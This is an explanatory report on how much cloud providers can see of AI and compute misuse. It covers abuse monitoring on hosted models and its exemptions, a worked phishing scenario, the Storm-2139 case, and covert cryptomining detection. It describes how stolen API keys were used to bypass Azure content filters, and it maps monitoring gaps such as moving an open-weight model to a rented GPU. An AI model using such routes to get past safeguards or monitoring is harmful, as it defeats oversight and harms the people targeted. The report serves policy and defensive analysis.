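# What cloud providers can and cannot see of AI misuse on rented computing power

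## What a provider sees at each level of cloud service

Cloud providers run data centres and rent out processing power, storage and network connections over the internet, charging by the hour or the month. Artificial intelligence relies heavily on the cloud because AI models run on accelerators, specialised chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and few firms can afford to buy these by the thousand. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Customers use accelerators mainly for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running large amounts of data through it. Inference uses the finished model to produce output, such as a picture or an answer to a question.

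Some customers rent this computing power to do harm, and others have no right to rent it at all. The cloud provider is often the only outsider that can see any of what they are doing, and how much it can see depends on what it sells. A provider that runs an AI model for its customers handles every question and answer, while one that rents out machines has the customer's account and bill, some network traffic and hardware readings, and has to infer the rest.

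### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means using computing power to break the law or the provider's terms, which are broadly similar across providers. The September 2021 *Acceptable Use Policy* of CoreWeave, a US company that specialises in renting out GPUs, bans customers from running phishing or other fraud, breaking into computer systems, spreading child abuse images or sexual images of people who have not consented, mining cryptocurrency without written permission, or concealing their identity. The 2025 version of Google's cloud policy applied its list of banned uses to resellers as well as direct customers. Nebius, another GPU specialist, may suspend a customer without notice for illegal, harmful or fraudulent activity.

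The cases in this report involve five kinds of misuse. The first is fraud and hacking, and the second is the production of abusive images. The third is covert mining, which means running cryptocurrency software on rented machines without permission. The fourth is access by customers whom sanctions or export rules exclude. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, last modified in June 2022, require each customer to declare that it is not in a sanctioned territory, such as Iran or North Korea, and not on a US list of prohibited parties. The fifth is undeclared large-scale training, which is misuse only where a law requires developers to declare large training runs. US Executive Order 14110 did so from 2023, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

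These activities need very different amounts of computing power. A fraudster or a maker of abusive images may need a single GPU for an evening, while a training run above the old US threshold would occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. A signal that reveals such a training run may be useless for detecting the smaller misuse.

### Five kinds of signal

Content is the most revealing data a provider can hold. It includes prompts and answers, or the customer's code, data and model files. Account and payment records include names, email addresses, company documents, bank cards and the internet addresses people log in from. Usage and billing records show which machines a customer rented, how many, and for how long. Network traffic shows how much data moved, when, and between which addresses, but seldom what the data contained, because customers usually encrypt it. Telemetry is a stream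 of readings from the hardware as it runs, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and chip activity.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assessed how far providers can trust each kind of information, using providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers, large and small. It found that providers already collect a wide range of customer details, but that customers can fake many of them. Customers can hardly alter billing data, which record which machines they hired and for how long. They can distort power and network readings, but only by making their own computation less efficient. Providers do not normally collect customers' code and data at all. Misuse is therefore hard to identify, because billing data, which are the hardest to falsify, show the size of a job but not its purpose.

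### From a hosted model to an empty rack

Large providers publish documents that divide security duties between themselves and their customers, usually under the name "shared responsibility". The documents are meant to settle who must fix which fault, but they also show roughly what each party can see, because whoever runs a layer of software can usually observe what passes through it. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility* describes duties that shift step by step to the provider as a customer moves from its own data centre, where it owns everything, to rented infrastructure, to platforms and finally to finished software. The table below sets out the ordinary case at five levels, starting with the one where the provider does most.

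| Level of service | Software the provider runs | Signals that reach the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Managed AI service | Everything, including the model | Content and all four other kinds |
| Platform for the customer's own model | Operating system and the software that serves the model | Content passes through its systems; all four other kinds |
| Virtual machine | Host system and hypervisor | Account, billing, network traffic, telemetry from outside the virtual machine |
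| Whole physical machine | Anything from network equipment alone to operating system and drivers | Account, billing, network traffic; telemetry varies |
| Space in a data centre | None | Contract and payments, power draw of the racks; traffic if it supplies the connection |

A managed AI service is a model that the provider hosts and customers use by sending requests. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, explains in its *Shared Responsibility Model* that for services of this type the provider operates the infrastructure, operating system and platform, while customers send data to an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests. A prompt arrives over an encrypted connection, the provider's software decrypts it, the model processes it, and the answer returns by the same route. Ordinary software cannot compute on encrypted text, so the provider's systems hold the prompt in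 readable form while the model processes it, which allows providers to run automatic abuse monitoring.

One level down, the customer brings its own model and the provider supplies a platform to run it on. The customer may have trained the model itself or may use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Any filter that the developer of an open-weight model applies to its own hosted version does not apply to downloaded copies. The provider's software still loads the model and passes requests to it, so content flows through the provider's systems, but no one checks it unless the provider or the customer has added a check.

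Many GPU clouds sell something close to this level as Kubernetes, a widely used system that starts, places and restarts software packages called containers across many machines. In NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* for cloud partners that build on its designs, the operator controls everything from the host operating system to the software that places containers, and the tenant looks after what runs inside them. CoreWeave likewise operates the server that receives a customer's instructions, the database that stores the state of the cluster, and the scheduler. That database also holds a description of each job, including the container it uses and the number of GPUs requested. The provider therefore has more information than a count of machines, although the customer chooses the labels and can make them uninformative.

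A virtual machine is a simulated computer. It runs on a hypervisor, the provider's software layer that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The hypervisor gives each virtual machine a share of the processors, memory and storage, and keeps customers out of each other's shares. The customer installs an operating system (the "guest") and its own programs on the virtual machine. AWS manages the host system and the virtualisation layer, and leaves the guest, its software and its firewall settings to the customer. Because the hypervisor sits underneath the guest, the provider could in principle read the guest's memory, unless the customer uses confidential computing, a hardware protection that hides memory from the provider. In normal operation, the provider measures the virtual machine from outside. It can tell that the processors are busy and that data are going to a certain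 address, but not which program is responsible.

Some customers rent the whole physical machine, which the industry calls bare metal. In its pure form, as Heim and colleagues describe it, the customer is responsible for all the software and the provider keeps control of the network. Of the information available to the provider, telemetry is reduced the most. They rate it as difficult on bare metal to measure how hard an accelerator's cores and memory are working, or to collect the chip's own counts of the operations it performs. Both are among the more useful clues to what a machine is doing.

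According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of GPU clouds, CoreWeave rents out machines without a hypervisor because nearly all its customers take whole machines, while Nebius and Crusoe use virtual machines because they make storage and network isolation easier. CoreWeave still maintains the operating system image and GPU drivers on its machines and continuously checks the hardware's health. Each machine also contains a data processing unit, a small separate computer that handles networking. CoreWeave uses it to filter incoming and outgoing traffic, enforce security rules and export logs and measurements, all independently of the system that runs the customer's work.

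CoreWeave also installs security software from CrowdStrike on its clusters by default. In a customer story, CrowdStrike describes a sensor that covers every container on a machine, including customers' containers, and elsewhere it promises CoreWeave real-time visibility into cloud workloads. CrowdStrike is promoting its product in both statements, and the software is meant to catch intruders, not to judge what paying customers compute. Still, the statements show that a provider can run a sensor beside its customers' software even on machines with no hypervisor. One provider may therefore see far more of a customer's activity than another, even when both sell the service as bare metal.

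The last level is colocation, where the tenant installs its own machines in a data centre and the provider supplies the building, power, cooling and guards. The tenant owns every layer of software, as in Microsoft's description of a company's own data centre. The provider knows who signed the contract, how much electricity the racks draw and who enters the building. If it also sells the tenant an internet connection, it can measure the traffic.

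CoreWeave is itself a tenant of this kind in some places, since it requires its "data center colocation providers" to follow the same security standards as it does. There may also be a reseller between the provider and the user, which rents cloud capacity and rents it out again to customers whom the original provider may not know. Where CoreWeave authorises resale, its terms treat the reseller as the customer, so the account is in the reseller's name. The original provider still receives billing data, traffic and telemetry from its own machines, but links them all to the reseller. Of the five signals, resale damages identity most.

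### What a provider could read and what it may read

At most of these levels, a provider could technically access content but ordinarily does not. Its staff may hold administrator rights, its hypervisor can read memory, and the files are stored on its disks. Whether anyone looks depends on how the provider has built the service and what it has promised.

Some of the limits on what a provider can see come from the system's design. CoreWeave encrypts files in its object storage and lets customers manage the encryption keys, so no one without the keys can read the stored files. Its employees may access customer data only for critical operations. Its separate processors let it watch and filter traffic, but they can also reduce its view of the customer's work, because its networking, storage and security functions need not run on the same hardware.

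The rest depends on the contract, and terms differ between customers. CoreWeave's standard terms give it a broad right to "access, read, preserve, and disclose" any information that it reasonably believes it needs in order to enforce the terms, investigate possible violations or deal with fraud. A very large customer can negotiate tighter limits, as Meta did in CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, which CoreWeave filed with the US financial regulator in 2025. In that agreement, CoreWeave promises not to access, use or share the data that Meta stores or processes, except as necessary to provide the service or as the law requires. CoreWeave may still access information and disclose it to public authorities in some cases, including fraud and security risk, but it must notify Meta where the law allows. Two contracts cannot establish a pattern for the industry, but the customers with the most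 computing power probably have the most leverage to negotiate who may look at their use of it.

Neither contract requires CoreWeave to look for misuse. Under its acceptable use policy, it may investigate suspected violations of which it has actual knowledge "but has no obligation" to do so, and both contracts release it from any duty to assess customer data for legal problems. The wide permission in the standard terms therefore matters mainly after something else, such as a complaint or an odd traffic pattern, has raised a suspicion. Heim and colleagues report that providers across the industry do not open customer data without permission unless they need to do so to maintain the system or the law compels them.

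AI has made it harder to divide duties between provider and customer. In a post about its security, CoreWeave writes that the old line between the two has "stretched", and asks who should be responsible for the integrity of model weights (the trained parameters), the protection of inference and the permissions of AI agents. The post is about protecting customers from attack, but the division also matters for detecting misuse, because a provider that takes over protecting a customer's model will see more of how people use it.

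### The feasibility ratings of 2024

Heim and colleagues, most of them at research institutes that work on AI policy, wanted cloud providers to serve as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in preventing money laundering. They rated how feasible the necessary tasks were with the technology of the time. The ratings most relevant to misuse follow.

| Task | Rating by Heim and colleagues | Conditions |
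|---|---|---|
| Checking who the customer is | Likely feasible | With a rigorous process, aimed at customers who rent on a large scale |
| Workload classification (inferring the type of job from outside signals) | Likely feasible | For large-scale training and inference |
| Compute accounting (estimating how much calculation a job used) | Feasible | For large-scale training and inference |
| Verifying code or data in detail | Not possible | Unless the provider reads the code or data; confidential computing could change this |
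| Cutting off an account | Highly feasible | Providers already do it |
| Cutting off a particular model | Not possible | Unless the provider reads the code or data |

Compute accounting earns the firmest rating of the three checks because the simplest version needs only billing records. The provider multiplies four numbers:

calculations ≈ chips × peak calculations per second per chip × seconds rented × share of the peak actually achieved

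The paper's example is the former US threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which it equates with about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 per cent of peak. That chip count looks high. Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at roughly 990 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, and at 34 per cent of that speed about 38,000 chips would be enough over the same period. Either way, only a handful of customers could come near the threshold. The provider can refine its estimate with chip counters, memory traffic or power readings, but the result is always an upper limit on the size of any single job, since the customer may have divided the same chips among many small ones.

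Classification relies on large jobs having recognisable patterns of hardware and network use. The authors expected a large training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant load, with heavy, regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. Inference usually produces a more variable load. Researchers have tested such classifiers on real measurements and found high accuracy under laboratory conditions, but the authors warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator.

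All three favourable ratings in the table assume that the customer is one of the very large developers that build the most advanced models. Heim and colleagues propose to ignore the vast majority of jobs on a provider's machines. Identity checks look feasible to them partly because such customers are few, so a provider could investigate each one as closely as banks investigate risky clients. No provider could do that for everyone who rents one GPU with a credit card. Telling inference from training does not help to catch a small customer who runs an open-weight model to write scam messages, since a legitimate chatbot on the same machine is also doing inference. To separate the two, a provider would have to read the content, which Heim and colleagues rate as impossible without access to the customer's code and data. Their definition of a compute provider also excludes services that offer ready-made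 models.

The ratings are also judgements made in March 2024, based on documents, interviews and published experiments rather than a working system of oversight. The paper predicts that the signs of a training run will change as algorithms and hardware change, and that providers will have to keep updating their methods. The ability to cut off an account is less likely to become outdated, because the provider controls the machines whatever software runs on them. For small-scale misuse, the difficulty is knowing which account to cut off.

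## The same model as a managed service and on a rented machine

A phishing gang might want 100,000 slightly different emails in good English that ask people to confirm their bank details. If an open-weight model writes well enough, the gang can send requests to a copy hosted by a cloud provider, or rent a machine with a GPU, download the model and run it there. The emails would be much the same either way.

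The job is small either way. Suppose each email takes 300 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, and one GPU produces 1,000 tokens a second when it handles many requests at once:

100,000 emails × 300 tokens ÷ 1,000 tokens per second = 30,000 seconds

That is a little over eight hours. Both figures are rough assumptions, but even with a tenfold error, one machine could finish the job within four days. Compute accounting would not distinguish the gang from other small customers.

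### Sending requests to a hosted model

To open an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the gang must give a name, a location and contact details, according to Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing against a group that had abused its AI service. When the gang then sends prompts, the provider can run them through classifiers, which are programs that assign a text or picture to a type of harm and attach a level of confidence.

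All three of the largest cloud companies use classifiers on hosted models. AWS reserves the right, in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, to run automatic checks on its managed AI service, Bedrock, for breaches of its own terms or a model developer's. According to a June 2026 version of that page, AWS may classify both prompts and answers, for its own models and other companies', including models that customers have adapted with their own data. Google runs safety classifiers on its equivalent service, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI.

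Microsoft also puts a filter between the model and the customer. In its usual mode, the filter holds back part of an answer, checks it, and either releases it or returns an error. In 2025, Microsoft described the filter as sorting content into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), each with four levels of severity. A phishing email fits none of these categories because it is written to look like an ordinary message, such as one from a bank.

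Microsoft's code of conduct for generative AI does forbid such emails, since it bars customers from impersonating a company without permission and from deceiving people in ways that harm them. To catch them, Microsoft relies mostly on a separate system, abuse monitoring, which looks for patterns across many requests. Microsoft scores a customer's behaviour on how often harmful content turns up, how severe it is and whether the conduct looks deliberate. Repeated attempts to get round a model's restrictions, for example, raise the score. AWS also uses its classifiers' results to look for recurring behaviour.

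A hundred thousand requests for letters from the same bank ought to stand out more than any single one. But both companies base their pattern detection at least partly on the classifiers' output, so text that a classifier rates as harmless may raise little suspicion. None of the three publishes how often its monitoring catches this kind of fraud or flags an innocent customer.

If the gang triggers the system, Microsoft may take a sample of its prompts and the model's answers for review. By default, another AI model reads the sample. An employee looks only when the automatic review is not confident enough or is unavailable. Microsoft requires these reviewers to work from secured computers, get a manager's approval for temporary access, and fetch individual requests by ID number.

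The provider then writes to the customer. Microsoft usually lets customers explain themselves or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases, and may suspend or end their access if they do neither. AWS sends its questions to the email address on the account and may suspend a customer who does not reply. These procedures suit a company whose employee or user has done something wrong, but a gang that signed up with a disposable address would lose little more than the account.

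### What providers store, and who reads it

A provider that stores prompts can review them if a suspicion arises later, for example after a bank complains. In early June 2026 AWS still told Bedrock customers that abuse detection was fully automatic, with no human review and no storage of prompts or answers. That changed for some models with Claude Fable 5, a closed model whose developer, Anthropic, requires human review as a condition of access, so the rules now depend heavily on the model.

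| Provider and model | What the provider stores for abuse monitoring | Limit | Who may examine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | Nothing routinely | None needed | No one routinely |
| AWS, OpenAI's closed models | Traffic that a classifier has flagged | 30 days | Automatic systems |
| AWS, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic | 30 days | Automatic systems; AWS staff for flagged traffic |
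| Google, under its ordinary rules | Prompts that need investigation | 90 days | Google staff |
| Google, models it designates "Advanced AI" | All prompts and answers | 30 days | Automatic tools of Google and the developer; Google staff for flagged prompts |
| Microsoft, models it sells directly | Prompts and answers set aside for human review | Not stated | Microsoft staff |

Google's rules come from a page titled *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Its "Advanced AI" list includes Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and several of OpenAI's closed models, such as GPT Astra. The list includes no open-weight models, and the page does not specify which rule covers open-weight models from other developers. AWS explicitly excludes gpt-oss from its storage list. So if the gang uses an open-weight model on Bedrock, its text may pass through a classifier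 without being stored for an investigator to read.

Images are an exception. Whichever model is used, AWS checks images on Bedrock for apparent child sexual abuse material and may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the authorities.

Lighter monitoring of open-weight models makes some sense, because a customer AWS turned away could download the model and run it elsewhere. A customer who lost access to a closed model through the service could no longer use it unless another provider also sold it.

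On Microsoft's support forum, Simon (2025) pointed out in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that a September 2024 version of the privacy page said all prompts and answers were stored for up to 30 days, and that the sentence giving this limit had since been removed. Microsoft's change log shows that it added AI review of prompts in November 2024. The automatic reviewer does not store what it reads, so the company may need to keep less than before, though it has not explained the deletion there.

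Providers also differ on whether a model's developer sees the traffic. Google requires customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. AWS has a setting for the same purpose, but AWS's *Data retention* calls it a legacy option and says that the company shares no content with developers today. AWS's own staff do the reviewing instead. Microsoft does not pass prompts to OpenAI or the developers of the other models it sells directly. If a gang moves between clouds, a developer that receives traffic from several of them could recognise the same text or methods in each, while a cloud provider sees only the activity on its own service.

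### Gaps in the managed service

The largest customers can often opt out of much of this. By default, Google does not log flagged prompts from customers with a negotiated Master Agreement. The rules differ for its own Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), which, judging by its name, has looser limits on hacking-related requests. Logs for that model stay in the customer's environment for up to 30 days and Google analyses them automatically, but customers with master agreements are still exempt from human review.

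Microsoft lets some customers apply for "modified" monitoring, which ends storage and human review, though automatic review may continue. Microsoft says detection may then be less accurate. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or a place in an eligible programme can apply, and the same rule covers customers that want to turn off its content filters. AWS lets customers set an account to retain nothing. This setting blocks access to models that require storage, but few do. For Claude Opus 4.8, for example, AWS keeps no prompts whatever the customer chooses. Some large customers are exempt from the storage requirement for Claude Fable 5 until the end of 2026.

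These exemptions have legitimate uses, since a hospital or a law firm may have no right to let a cloud company's employees read its documents. A phishing gang with a credit card would not qualify for most exemptions, but a thief using a hospital's credentials would get any exemption the hospital had.

The provider also has no direct view of its customers' users. Many customers build a product on a hosted model and sell it to the public, so the gang may be one of thousands of people using a customer's writing assistant. AWS makes the customer responsible for what its users send. Microsoft requires customers to set up measures against fraudulent users, and a warning about the gang would go to the company that sells the writing assistant. That company knows its users better than Microsoft does, but it may be a small firm with no one assigned to look for misuse.

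Customers can also miss activity in their own accounts. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS logs changes to Bedrock's data-retention setting under a different source from ordinary Bedrock activity. A company whose security tools watch only the usual source would not see someone change how long AWS keeps its prompts.

### Running the model on a rented machine

A customer can easily leave the monitored service. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes several ways to run a model from the same catalog. If Microsoft hosts the model, a safety service screens prompts and answers when filtering is on. The customer can instead put the model on dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages, or download it and run it anywhere. Microsoft accepts no responsibility for how a customer processes data with a downloaded model, and it has not evaluated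 the open models in the catalog that come from the public repository Hugging Face.

Providers can still run some checks on models that move to dedicated machines. AWS says in *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* that it may run its classifiers on models that customers build with its Nova Forge service and deploy on SageMaker, its platform for customers' own models. AWS can add this check because it supplies both the model family and the platform, whereas it supplies neither on a plain rented machine.

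To rent such a machine, the gang has to open an account again, and the identity checks may be no weaker than before. It then downloads the model, which shows up as many gigabytes arriving from a public address, but thousands of honest customers download the same files. The GPU runs at high load for about eight hours. At roughly four characters per token, the finished emails come to about 120 megabytes, as much data as a few minutes of high-definition video. The bill and the power readings would be the same if the gang were writing product descriptions.

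The rules for a rented machine are at least as strict as those for the managed service. The gang breaks CoreWeave's ban on phishing with its first email. Microsoft's general customer agreement, which covers rented machines as well as AI services, holds customers responsible for what their users do and forbids them to use Microsoft's products "to offer hosting services to a third party". A provider might notice a breach of the hosting rule, because a machine that serves the public exchanges traffic with many outside addresses. It is very unlikely to notice the phishing from the machine's outward behaviour, unless the gang also sends its emails from there and causes a burst of outgoing mail.

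| Step | Hosted open-weight model | Same model on a rented GPU machine |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Name, contact details, payment | The same |
| Obtaining the model | The provider knows which model the customer uses | The provider sees a large download |
| Writing the emails | Classifiers can read prompts and answers | The provider sees a busy GPU |
| Storing evidence | Usage records; sometimes flagged prompts | Bills and traffic records; files on a disk that the provider normally leaves closed |
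| Noticing the abuse | Automatic systems, reviewers, sometimes the model's developer | Mostly people outside, such as recipients and their banks |
| Acting on it | Block a request, question the customer, or withdraw the model or the account | Question the customer or close the account |

Providers do send warnings about other kinds of abuse on rented machines. Google Cloud logs suspected events such as cryptocurrency mining for the customer to see, on what it calls a best-effort basis. Microsoft alerts resellers when it suspects fraud in a customer's subscription and asks them to check whether the activity is legitimate. Both warnings are designed for an honest customer or reseller who would want to know about an intruder. If the gang had rented the machine from Google in its own name, Google's warning would go to the gang.

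### Storm-2139

The best-documented case of abuse on a managed service involved a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public places, used them to get into accounts with AI services, and altered what those services would produce. They then resold the access, with instructions for making harmful images. The output included nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

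The stolen credentials included API keys, secret strings that a program sends with each request to identify the account. Microsoft restricted its Azure OpenAI Service to customers who met its eligibility criteria and ran content filters on their requests. The thieves avoided the eligibility check by using accounts whose owners had already passed it. According to the complaint, they also bypassed the filters and made thousands of harmful images.

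CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures* dates the discovery to July and August 2024. Tech Monitor reports that Microsoft noticed the activity in July while reviewing irregular use of API keys and requests. If so, the first clue may have been unusual account activity rather than the pictures. A provider of rented machines also keeps usage records and could spot a stolen account in much the same way when a customer's bill suddenly jumps.

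The managed service helped more in working out what each person had done. In its complaint, Microsoft accuses four unnamed users of making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. It accuses three others of breaking in but says they did not appear to have made anything that violated its terms. A provider that rented out the machines would have struggled to tell the two groups apart, because both would have looked like people using somebody else's account.

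But the content did not reveal who these people were, and the account records pointed to the victims. Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants in a US federal court in December 2024, and the court allowed it to seize a website that the network relied on. After the court papers became public in January 2025, members blamed one another in the group's online channels, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. In one message, the sender claimed that a single relay had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published that figure without confirming it.

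By late February Microsoft had named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement. All of this is Microsoft's account of people it was suing.

The scheme also used a rented machine. Microsoft alleges that the network's software copied finished images to a computer at an AWS address in Virginia, which formed one end of the tunnel into Azure. AWS could see that one of its addresses was exchanging data with Microsoft's cloud, but such traffic is presumably very common. The complaint lists AWS among the scheme's victims. It also accuses one defendant of running similar software against Google's cloud with what appeared to be stolen keys, so several providers each held part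 of the evidence.

### Why there are so few cases on rented hardware

Storm-2139 used a rented machine as a relay, while the model ran at Microsoft. There is very little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 of criminals running open-weight models on GPUs they had rented. No provider seems to have published an account like Microsoft's, which gave a method of discovery, a count of harmful outputs and a list of suspects.

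That would be the case even if such misuse were common. The provider has no collection of phishing emails to report on. The recipient of one sees text and a link, and neither shows which model wrote the text or where it ran. Police who seize a rented machine may find the model on its disk, but they are likely to charge the renter with fraud, and the model may never be mentioned. A provider that closes an account after a complaint has little reason to announce it. The abusive-image sites covered in a later section became known because outsiders searched for them.

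Some misuse may also never reach a rented machine. Many open-weight models run on an ordinary gaming computer, so a small gang that owns one doesn't need to give a cloud company its payment details. Others may prefer stolen API keys, as the customers of Storm-2139 did, because these provide a stronger model at someone else's expense. There are therefore reasons to expect only a modest amount of misuse on rented machines, as well as reasons to expect poor records of it, and the published cases are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

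Most of the abuse that anyone can see happens on hosted models, because the companies that host them can describe what they catch. Their reports make it look as if most abuse happens there.

### What a customer loses by switching

An abuser who leaves a closed hosted model for an open-weight one escapes most of the monitoring but usually has to accept a weaker model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one score, the Intelligence Index. In *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it gave Anthropic's closed model of that name 58 points, the highest score as of late September 2026. The best open-weight model that month scored 46.3, according to its Chinese developer, Xiaomi (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*). The gap is about 12 points, or a fifth of the leader's score. One release can change the gap by several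 points, since the top closed models scored 53 earlier in September.

Models far below the top of the index can easily write short, fluent emails, so the phishing gang loses almost nothing by running its own. A group that wanted help with a long and difficult task, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software, would probably lose more. For several of the closed models most likely to be useful for such work, including Claude Mythos and GPT Astra, Google by default stores every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, whether or not a classifier has flagged them.

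## Finding covert cryptocurrency mining on rented machines

A phishing gang that runs its own model on a rented GPU gives the provider almost no evidence to act on. Providers have had more success against covert cryptocurrency mining, even though miners also use ordinary rented machines and keep the processors busy for hours. Providers can often recognise mining from a machine's memory, network connections or bill.

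Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Monero reward people for running their networks. A mining program makes huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, called proof of work, and a correct guess earns new coins. Miners usually join a pool, a service that hands out the work and shares the reward. Mining without specialised hardware costs more in electricity than the coins are worth, according to *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019), but it becomes profitable when someone else pays for the machine.

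Cloud accounts are therefore attractive to thieves. Microsoft describes attackers who use stolen credentials to create large amounts of computing capacity, preferring the processors that mine fastest, and then install mining software on it. Aragon Research's *Google Cloud* reports that Google found miners on 43 of the 50 compromised machines it reviewed on its cloud in 2021. The sample is small and old, and it leaves out any miners that Google had not noticed.

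In November 2025 an attacker used stolen credentials to start cryptocurrency miners in the accounts of AWS customers. The Hacker News (2025), which saw Amazon's report before publication, reports that the attacker worked from a machine at another hosting company, checked what each account could do, and had miners running within ten minutes of getting in.

### Reading a guest's memory from the hypervisor

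Google announced Virtual Machine Threat Detection in February 2022. Security software normally runs inside the machine it protects, where it uses processor time, needs maintenance and can be switched off by an attacker. Google built its detector into the hypervisor instead. A product manager called the result "hard-to-tamper-with" in Help Net Security's *Google announces threat detection for virtual machines in its cloud*.

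Google Cloud scans a virtual machine's memory immediately after the customer creates the machine, and then every 30 minutes. The hypervisor reads the memory while the virtual machine keeps running. The scan uses none of the virtual machine's processor time and needs no network connection or software inside it.

Google then extracts facts from what it has read, including the names of the running applications, the processor time each one uses, and information about the machine code each has executed. Google also computes hashes of the memory pages, the small blocks into which an operating system divides memory. A hash is a short number calculated from a block of data. Identical blocks always give the same hash, so Google can recognise a known program without storing a copy of it. The service also uses hardware performance counters, which are processor registers that count events such as failed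 attempts to find data in the processor's fast memory.

The service checks the hashes against those of known mining software. Google Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* lists about 70 such programs. The service also searches memory for patterns using rules written in YARA, a language that malware researchers use to describe suspicious files. Google lists ten of these rules. Some identify a particular program, while others look for the routines or fixed numbers that a type of puzzle requires. These can catch an unlisted program that solves the same type of puzzle. Google also has a general label for suspected miners that it cannot identify.

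A match produces a report in the customer's security console. In one of Google's sample reports, the service recognised XMRig, a common mining program, by its hash and by four pattern rules. The report gives the program's location on the disk and the command that started it. Google leaves the report open until the customer closes it, because later scans cannot show whether the miner is gone or has changed to avoid detection.

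A match does not always mean that someone is mining. Google's list includes Geth, which many people run to take part in the Ethereum network, and Ethereum has not used mining since 2022.

The service cannot scan Google's Confidential VMs, whose memory is encrypted, or machines with Arm-based processors. It looks mainly for Linux programs and finds few Windows miners. Because the memory scan works only on Google's own hypervisor, it does not cover a company's own data centre or another cloud. A provider that rents out whole physical machines without a hypervisor, as CoreWeave does, would have to put a detector somewhere else.

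### How customers agree to the scan

Providers normally measure a virtual machine from outside, but Google's scan reads the machine's memory, which can hold passwords, medical records or the prompts that people send to a model. The scan is therefore a form of inspection, even though its purpose is narrow.

Google Cloud says that it processes the data with automated systems, encrypts it in transit, and analyses only what it needs to detect threats. It scans memory in the region where the machine runs, but may store the findings elsewhere. It also makes temporary copies of customers' disks at least once a day and checks the program files on them for known malware. It cannot do this for disks encrypted with keys the customer supplies or manages.

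The service is part of Google Cloud's Security Command Center Premium package. Customers had to opt in during the 2022 preview, but Google Cloud turns it on by default for those who joined the package after 15 July 2022. An administrator can turn it off for the whole organisation or a single project, or disable one type of detection. In practice, customers consent by buying the package and leaving the setting alone, but people whose records may be in the memory, such as a hospital's patients, cannot opt out.

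This arrangement suits a company that wants to know about intruders, but a criminal who rents a machine in his own name has no reason to buy the service. Google has shown that a cloud provider can inspect guests from the hypervisor on a large scale, but it offers the service to protect customers rather than to police them.

### Connections to mining services

A miner in a pool has to contact the pool repeatedly to collect work and return results. Even if the miner encrypts these messages, the provider can see where they go.

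AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* lists alerts from GuardDuty, its threat detection service, for a virtual machine that contacts an internet address associated with cryptocurrency or looks up a domain name associated with it. The first alert relies on flow logs, which record the addresses that a machine exchanges traffic with, and the second relies on records of domain lookups. AWS rates both as high severity by default. If the customer does deal in cryptocurrency, AWS recommends a rule that silences the alert for that machine.

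AWS prohibits cryptocurrency mining without its written approval. Applicants must describe the purpose, the type of mining, the number of machines and how they will keep intruders out, and AWS monitors the miners it approves. An investigator who finds a miner can therefore ask the customer for the approval, and does not need to know what the coins are for.

GuardDuty can also detect mining software as it runs, but only if the customer turns on an extra feature that places a small program on the machine. Customers may combine the signals, as AWS did in the November 2025 campaign. AWS says in *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* that it linked evidence from virtual machines and containers into one critical-severity alert.

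### Sudden changes in the bill

Many victims discover a miner from its cost, which AWS puts at hundreds to thousands of dollars. AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection tool models a customer's usual spending and sends an alert when spending departs from it. The alert breaks the increase down by service, account, region and type of use, so a company that normally rents ten small machines in Ireland can see that someone has started fifty large ones in Brazil.

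The tool is slower than the others. AWS runs it about three times a day on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, so detection may take a full day. Suppose a thief starts 20 machines that cost $10 an hour each:

20 machines × $10 per hour × 24 hours = $4,800

Earlier versions compared the unfinished current day with complete past days, which delayed some alerts. In November, AWS (2025) switched to comparing the latest 24 hours with the same period on previous days.

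The tool also needs ten days of history before it can assess spending on a service the customer has just started to use. This is a small problem when a long-standing customer's account is stolen, but an account that a criminal opened yesterday has no normal bill to compare with.

### Detectors in published research

Researchers have worked on detecting covert mining for about a decade, partly because providers lose money too. *Mining on someone else's dime* (Tahir, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2017) lists the providers' losses as extra power, cooling, and the capacity that paying customers cannot use. Its detector, MineGuard, looked for miners across groups of virtual machines.

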